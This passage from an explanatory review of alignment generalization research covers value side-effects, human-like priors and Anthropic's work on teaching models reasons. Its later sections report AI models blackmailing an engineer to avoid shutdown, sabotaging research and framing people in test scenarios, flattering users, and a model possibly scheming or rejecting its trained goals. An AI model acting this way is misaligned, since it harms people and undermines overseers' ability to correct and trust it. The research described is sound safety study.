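The model with the beneficial training lost only 0.07 and 0.08 when it learned to give the same bad advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that the comparison model had not had a long course of reinforcement learning, so any such course might have made the first model equally resistant.

The researchers also accept that the tests may be closer to the training than they look. A truthful answer about a medical study and an honest report about a coding task both depend on honesty, despite their different subjects. Most people would expect someone who is careful about the truth in one field to be fairly careful in another, so this kind of spread resembles a human expectation. The spread has limits, though, because when the researchers compared OpenAI's models on many alignment tests, scores on different tests were only weakly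 correlated, at 0.107 on average. If all good behaviour came from a single underlying trait, the correlation would be much higher.

### Sixty-six values

Good values can also have unwelcome side effects. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in 2026 that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less accurate and more likely to flatter users. Developers would need to know how each value affects the others to predict such effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) mapped these relationships systematically in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*.

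Liu and colleagues started from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. Other researchers had already split it into 211 principles. Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and kept the 66 principles that a single reply could clearly follow or violate. These include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone, keeping quiet about personal political opinions and preferring reversible actions to irreversible ones.

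The researchers then trained a separate copy of a model on each of 49 of these values. They did this with four open models and two training methods, which made eight experiments. The models came from two families, Olmo and Qwen, and had between 7 and 32 billion weights. In the first method, each copy learned from 4,000 pairs of existing replies in which one reply followed the value more closely than the other. In the second, it learned to imitate 5,000 new replies written to follow the value.

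To measure the effects on all 66 values, they wrote scenarios in which two values call for different actions. For example, honesty might require telling a proud author that their novel is dull, while another value favours going along with the author's plans. After quality checks, 11,188 scenarios remained. A language model judged how closely each reply followed each of the two values. Each value's score, between 0 and 1, was the average of these judgments over all scenarios involving that value.

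Suppose a model scores *a* on some value before training on a different value, and *a′* afterwards. The generalization score is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same

(a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5, because training has closed half the gap to a perfect score. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5, because the score has halved. The scale runs from −1 to 1 whether a value starts high or low, so changes in different values are comparable.

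Training on a value usually worked, with average scores on that value between 0.26 and 0.42 across the eight experiments. The side effects on other values were smaller but still considerable. Liu and colleagues give the two figures side by side for only one experiment, which used the smaller Qwen model and paired replies. In that experiment, the average was 0.33 for the trained value, and the average size of the effect on other values was 0.18. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79 per cent of the model's score on another.

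### Predicting the side effects

Liu and colleagues tested five ways to predict these effects before training. The simplest compares the descriptions of two values. A small language model turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training on one value should strengthen the other more when their embeddings are more similar. A second method does the same with examples of replies that follow or violate each value.

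The other three methods examine the internal workings of the model about to be trained. The most intuitive uses "persona vectors". The researchers have the model produce replies that follow a value and replies that oppose it, and record its internal activity for both. The vector for that value is the average difference in activity between the two sets of replies. If the vectors for two values point in similar directions, training on one should strengthen the other. Another method estimates the direction in which training would push the model's activity. The third compares the weights of models briefly trained for and against each value.

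The test measured whether pairs of values that a method rated as more similar also had higher generalization scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The best methods based on internal activity reached 0.45, while written descriptions reached 0.05, which makes them practically useless for predicting generalization. Examples of replies did much better than descriptions, even with the same embedding model, but worse than the best internal methods.

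Predictions based on similarity cannot reach a correlation of 1 because similarity is the same in both directions, while the effects of training are not. For example, training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. Liu and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair and correlated the averages with the original scores. They treat the result, 0.89, as the ceiling. Against that ceiling, a correlation of 0.45 is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

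Besides side effects, persona vectors also predicted how well models returned to their values after a reply that violated one. The researchers trained 64 models on different sets of six values. They then inserted a violating reply into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model's next reply followed its values again. Models did better when the vectors for their six values were more alike, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation with how alike the values' written descriptions were was 0.12, which could be chance.

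### Do different models agree?

The four base models organised the 66 values in similar ways. For each model in each of the eight experiments, Liu and colleagues mapped how similar the persona vectors were for every pair of values. The average correlation between two maps was 0.84. For the measured effects of training, it was somewhat lower, at 0.76.

The correlations behind that second average depended more on the training method (paired or imitated replies) than on the model (Olmo or Qwen). When two different models had the same kind of training, the effects of training correlated at between 0.87 and 0.94. When the training method differed, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.69, even for the same model.

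The high figures partly reflect shared data, because models trained by the same method learned each value from the same examples. If the examples of honest feedback were also long, all four models would have learned to write at length. The lower figures are a better guide to the effects of the values themselves, because they compare models trained on different examples by different methods. The agreement there is still substantial.

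Like the convergence of vision and language models, the agreement may come from overlapping training data, so it does not show that the models share people's understanding of values.

### What a human comparison would need

People might still be able to foresee how values spread even though written descriptions failed to predict it, because the descriptions were compared using embeddings rather than human judgement. Embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about. Two of the 66 values are helping people with legal but risky choices and declining to enable self-destructive behaviour. Their descriptions share a topic, but a model that started doing more of the first might well do less of the second. A person would notice this tension at once, but a comparison of embeddings could easily miss it.

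Another of the paper's results comes closer to a human standard. Liu and colleagues took 266 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, grouped them by their persona vectors, and got four groups, which they call attunement, rigour, stewardship and integrity. They then measured how well this grouping and two older ones put together values whose training has similar side effects. A score of zero means the grouping does no better than random groups, and higher is better.

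| Basis of the grouping | Score |
|---|---|
| Persona vectors | 2.61 |
| Categories drawn from theories of human values | 1.62 |
| Similarity of written descriptions | 0.95 |

The human categories predicted how trained values spread better than similar wording did, but worse than the model's own map. This suggests that people's understanding of values partly matches how values spread in models. But a language model sorted the values into the human categories, and psychologists did not design those categories to predict the effects of training.

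Another hint comes from a much smaller study, *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), in which Jo trained a one-billion-weight model to match the distribution of Americans' answers to survey questions on one topic, then tested it on others. The match improved for almost every combination of training and test topics, with the largest gains on pairs that Jo considered natural, such as politics and trust in institutions. Yet a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* began to tell jokes without punchlines, probably because it had learned to keep its answers short.

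Researchers could test the resemblance claim directly by showing people the 66 descriptions and asking how someone who became more committed to one value would change on each of the others. Correlating the answers with the measured effects would allow a comparison with the embeddings and the persona vectors. Agreement between respondents would again set the human ceiling. It would also help to ask the same question about a chatbot, because respondents in the insecure-code survey had to predict a machine's behavior and might have been more accurate using their intuitions about people.

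## Ways to give a model a more human prior

Comparing people's predictions with a model's behaviour would show how far their priors differ. To narrow the gap, researchers have proposed letting people judge the hypotheses a network learns, training networks on human judgments of similarity, building a written prior into a network's starting weights, and teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour. It is not always clear whether such methods change the prior or only add data, which reduces the prior's influence.

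### Instructions that people find plausible

Christiano's remedy for the husky problem, proposed in 2020, was to let people take the step from snow to grass. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* sets out a simplified version. The method searches for written instructions, called *z*, on how to tell the breeds apart. The best *z* is the one that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

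Here P(z) is how probable people find the instructions before they see any labels. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to label *y* for photo *x* if they assumed the instructions were true, and Σ adds its logarithm over all the training photos. The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with human judgments in place of the network's.

People can't judge every candidate, so networks learn to predict both kinds of judgment from a sample. Few people could state a probability for a page of instructions, but they can say which of two pages is more plausible, and a network can learn from those comparisons. After the search, people use the winning instructions to label some of the new photos, including huskies on grass. A final network learns to imitate those labels and labels the remaining photos. Each network therefore only has to predict human judgments on cases like the ones it learned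 from.

In the earlier example, people gave "white ground" and "wolf-like dog" odds of 1:99. Both rules fit the training labels equally well, so the sums are equal and "wolf-like dog" comes out ahead by ln 99, or about 4.6. A photo whose label has probability 0.98 under "white ground" and 0.02 under "wolf-like dog" moves the difference by 3.9 towards "white ground", so two such photos would outweigh people's odds and reverse the result.

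Barnes calls the scheme a research proposal rather than an algorithm. One difficulty is that much of what a vision network learns is hard to put into words. Barnes suggests that *z* could instead be a network with notes on what its parts detect. People could then label a photo by checking whether the detectors for fluffy coats and pointy ears respond. But a note that calls the snow detector a "husky detector" would fit the training photos just as well. People would have to notice that this detector's response does not depend on ears, tail or coat, and reject the note as implausible.

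*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a detailed review of the idea, identifies the size of *z* as the more basic problem. To compete with an ordinary network, *z* might have to contain as much text as a library. Someone labelling one photo needs only the relevant page, but someone judging how plausible *z* is has to consider all of it. If *z* makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004 per cent. If the claims are either all true or all false, that chance is 99 per cent.

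Judging a few claims at a time does not solve this. For example, three claims about the roll of a four-sided die might be that it is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4. Any two are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If we replace the last claim with "it is 2 or 3", any two are still true together a quarter of the time, but all three never are. Someone who checked only pairs could not tell which set of claims can all be true. Searching over many candidates makes such mistakes more likely to matter, because the search tends to pick candidates that people overrate.

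Christiano came to think that *z* would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network it competes with. People would then have to understand that network well enough to judge it, which interpretability researchers are already trying to do by other means. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that the final network might imitate people only to achieve some other goal, so the method does not rule out a schemer.

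The method also copies people's mistakes, such as the belief that heavy things sink. This matters less for learning what people value, because there people's judgments are the standard.

### Training on human similarity judgments

A less ambitious approach changes which things a network treats as alike. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out when this should help. In their model, a teacher describes a new object by saying which of two familiar objects it is more like. If the learner's sense of similarity differs from the teacher's on a share ε of such questions, each answer gives the learner

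1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information. That is about 0.53 bits when they differ on 10 per cent of questions, 0.12 at 30 per cent and nothing at 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent it rises again, because a learner who knows that most answers are reversed can turn them round. Networks that agree with people either a lot or very little should therefore learn from few examples better than those in between.

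Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this U-shaped pattern when they compared 491 vision networks with over 425,000 human judgments. It also appeared on a set of natural photos that networks tend to get wrong. By one measure of agreement, the five networks that agreed most with people got 60 per cent of these photos right, the middle five 10 per cent, and the five that agreed least 31 per cent. Agreement accounted for about a fifth of the differences between networks in how well they learned a category from a single example.

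The theory may not correctly explain the networks that agreed least with people. The BEiT family of networks agreed very little with people but learned well from few examples. A network that sorts pictures in its own useful way, like the invented one that recognised poisonous mushrooms by their gills, would also combine low agreement with good learning, without reversing anybody's answers. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that agreement with people is often sufficient for good generalization but not necessary. For problems such as protein folding, they recommend matching the laws of physics instead of human judgment.

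The comparison could not show that agreement with people caused the better learning, because these networks already existed and differed in many ways. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, November 2025) comes closer to showing this, because it retrained networks to agree with people and measured what changed.

The researchers used people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that this collection covers only a few thousand images, so a large network trained on it directly soon memorises the images and loses earlier skills. The researchers therefore left a strong vision network unchanged and trained only a small adjustment to its output. This teacher network matched people's choices 61.7 per cent of the time, and the best achievable score was about 67 per cent.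 It then made millions of odd-one-out choices about a million other images, which the researchers used to retrain several student networks.

The students were tested on new choices from 473 people. The table shows how often the networks picked the same picture as most people, and how often a single person agreed with the majority of the others.

| What the three pictures tested | Before retraining | After retraining | One person |
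|---|---|---|---|
| Broad differences, such as animals and vehicles | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

On broad differences, the retrained networks agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. This is possible because the teacher had learned from many people's choices, while each person has quirks. The retrained networks were also more uncertain about the choices that took people longer.

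The networks then had to learn new categories from one labelled picture each. Retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. This is direct evidence of a changed prior, because each network received the same labelled pictures before and after retraining. Before retraining, one network placed lizards close to plants and fruit with similar textures or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals, so a picture of a lizard became a much better example of "animal".

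Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photos that networks tend to misclassify. Some of these gains may come from the teacher, which was a powerful network even before it learned from people. The researchers warn against copying human judgment too closely, since it is often flawed and inconsistent and may vary between cultures. Their method also ignores context, although people may group the same three pictures differently for different purposes.

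### From similarity to values

If a household robot takes candy without paying and its owner objects, the owner wants it to conclude that it should not steal a bicycle either. Whether the robot draws that conclusion depends on which actions it treats as similar. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether a human-like sense of similarity helps models generalize in this way.

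Their learning programs predict the score of a new action from the scores of similar ones. In the simplest case, with two known actions, the prediction is

s × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + r)

where y₁ and y₂ are the known scores, *s* is how similar the new action is to each known one, and *r* is how similar the known ones are to each other. Suppose the robot has received scores of −2 and −1 for two small thefts, and *r* is 0.5. If it treats stealing a bicycle as fairly similar to them, with *s* at 0.6, it predicts −1.2. With *s* at 0.1 it predicts −0.2, which makes the theft look almost harmless.

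The experiment used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to each other. Language models also rated the similarity of the actions, and a program used one model's ratings at a time to learn the human moral scores. The program trained on 25 of the actions, choosing from ten at a time and receiving a score for each choice. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

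Programs that used more human-like similarity ratings chose better actions in both phases and took fewer immoral ones while learning. Wynn and colleagues repeated the test with ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness. The one clear exception was difficulty, where human-like similarity did not significantly help with unseen actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because people differ too much in what they find difficult. In a control test where the program had to learn the number of characters in each description, human similarity ratings were not the best guide.

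The language models differed in general quality as well as in how closely they matched people, so similarity may not explain all of the effect. Wynn and colleagues varied similarity alone in simulations, and performance fell as they corrupted it. But they had calculated the "correct" similarities from the moral scores themselves, so corrupting them was bound to lower performance. Also, the human ratings came from English-speaking Americans online, and the actions all concerned justice.

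The researchers also built the programs to seek high human ratings, so the experiment does not test whether a model that can predict people's values would act on them.

### Building a written prior into the starting weights

If researchers can write a prior as a program, they can try to transfer it to a network. McCoy and Griffiths did this for formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule, in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023). One language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Their program builds rules from a few basic operations, and rules that need fewer operations are more probable.

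They then used meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks better. In each of 25,000 rounds, the program picks a language, and a copy of the network trains on some of its strings and is tested on others. The procedure then adjusts the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn that language better. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. The method worked less well with transformers.

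McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 languages that had not appeared in the practice rounds. It learned them from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian program designed for the task, while an ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many. The network was also much faster than the Bayesian program, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, compared with between one minute and seven days.

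The network could also learn English, which would be too much for the Bayesian program. After training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to their children, it predicted the next word only slightly better than an ordinary network, with a perplexity of 19.67 instead of 19.75. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. The gap was wider with a small network and one thirty-second of the text (51.2 against 57.4), as expected when data are scarce. The network also did better on sentences that string several phrases together, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue."

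Researchers disagree about whether the network had acquired the intended prior. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, reasoned that if practice on mostly simple languages instils a preference for simplicity, practice on more complex ones should do harm, but it did not. Practising on a single language could even help as much as practising on 5,000, if that language required a useful skill such as counting. When the researchers switched to a type of network that cannot count in the same way, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that practice gives the network ready-made mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simple rules.

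In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026), Well, Tarshish and colleagues go further and deny that the method instils a prior at all. They argue that a Bayesian learner weighs the prior against the data throughout learning, whereas this network only starts with good initial weights and then minimises its errors like any other. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 more, the network fitted its training strings better but new strings worse in all 56 languages, though more clearly in some than in others.

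They also criticise the original score, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. Their clearest example is the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, where a string ends once it has as many b's as a's. The table shows the original score, where 1 is perfect, and the largest number of a's for which the network correctly predicted the end of the string.

| Training strings | Most a's in training | Original score | Most a's handled correctly |
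|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

Given 1,000 strings, the Bayesian program learned the rule itself and would be right for strings of any length. The network scored perfectly when given 1,000 or more strings but never learned to count without limit, although LSTMs can.

The dispute is partly about what "prior" means. If it means something every untrained network has, then practice did change the network's prior, since the network generalized very differently from an ordinary one given the same few strings. But the results suggest that the new prior was not the one the researchers had written down, and that further training can gradually erase it.

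To apply the method to values, someone would also have to write down the human prior. McCoy and Griffiths suggest using Bayesian models of human thought for this, and note that even for language, nobody has settled which biases people have. They propose giving rival sets of biases to different networks and seeing which network learns most like a person. For values, the program would need something like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, which people apply but can't list.

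### Teaching reasons

Developers of language models can instead describe good behaviour in ordinary prose. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic used this approach after models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame gaps in the safety training, which consisted largely of conversations and included no cases in which the model acted on its own using software tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI characters that it had learned in pretraining. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

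The researchers first tried training the model on similar temptations. Claude generated thousands of scenarios with an unethical way to reach a goal, and the researchers kept only the replies that did not take it. They added instructions to get replies with more ethical reasoning, then removed the instructions before training. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

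| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

"Reasoning" here means the explanation in the model's visible reply, not hidden reasoning. In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training looks much less like the tests. That training still matched the result of the largest set of temptations, with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

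The content of the advice mattered more than the topic. Claude had rewritten each reply to follow Anthropic's constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19 per cent. The reasons given in the replies may not fully explain the drop from 15 to 3 per cent. The most effective instructions also told the model to oppose deception, act openly and leave final decisions to people, so the replies expressed those values more strongly as well as explaining them.

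A model could do well on the tests and still behave badly elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the artificial temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, in situations unlike that training. The experimental model trained on 3 million tokens of advice also did better overall than those trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of temptations on a broader assessment.

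Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories in which AI characters behave admirably. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult everyday conversations. Some showed characters setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism, because the researchers hoped the model would generalize as a psychologically healthy person might. After training on a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

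### A new prior or more data

All of this is, in one sense, more data, but it can also shape the prior, because a Bayesian learner's posterior after one set of observations is its prior for the next. Whether a document counts as data or as part of the prior therefore depends on which stage of training we are asking about.

We can still test whether earlier training has changed the prior for a later stage by keeping the later stage the same. Kutasov and colleagues trained only some of their models on the stories, then trained all of them on the same general conversations. The models trained on the stories misbehaved less. Baines and colleagues had found the same kind of effect with choices that fit two motives equally well. In both experiments, the earlier documents changed what the models learned from later examples, so they changed the models' prior in the sense used here.

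Training on temptations that resemble the test works more like adding photos of huskies on grass, which fixes the model's behaviour in the cases it covers and may change little else. *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends deliberately covering many more cases. It compares the problem to recognising forks, where a network that has seen forks with three and five tines may recognise one with four but is quite likely to fail on one with two or six. Developers should therefore train models directly on the decisions that matter most, such as whether to help a user copy the model's weights out of its developer's control.

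A changed prior is useful only if it lasts through further training. McCoy and Griffiths's starting weights lost some of their benefit within about 50 passes. Anthropic's results are more encouraging, because the improvement from constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not conflict with what the model had learned from the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

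The models had also learned the description of Claude better than they had adopted it. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did so.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* warns that such gaps could become dangerous in a model that reasons well. Suppose developers train a model to seek power ruthlessly, then briefly train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never do so. If the model reasons well, it might examine the evidence about itself and decide that this conclusion is wrong. Commercial models also receive conflicting training, though it is less extreme, because developers train them to follow instructions, keep users engaged and solve hard problems. Explicit reasons could help a model settle on the goals in the documents if most of its training supports them, but otherwise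 the model may treat the documents as false.
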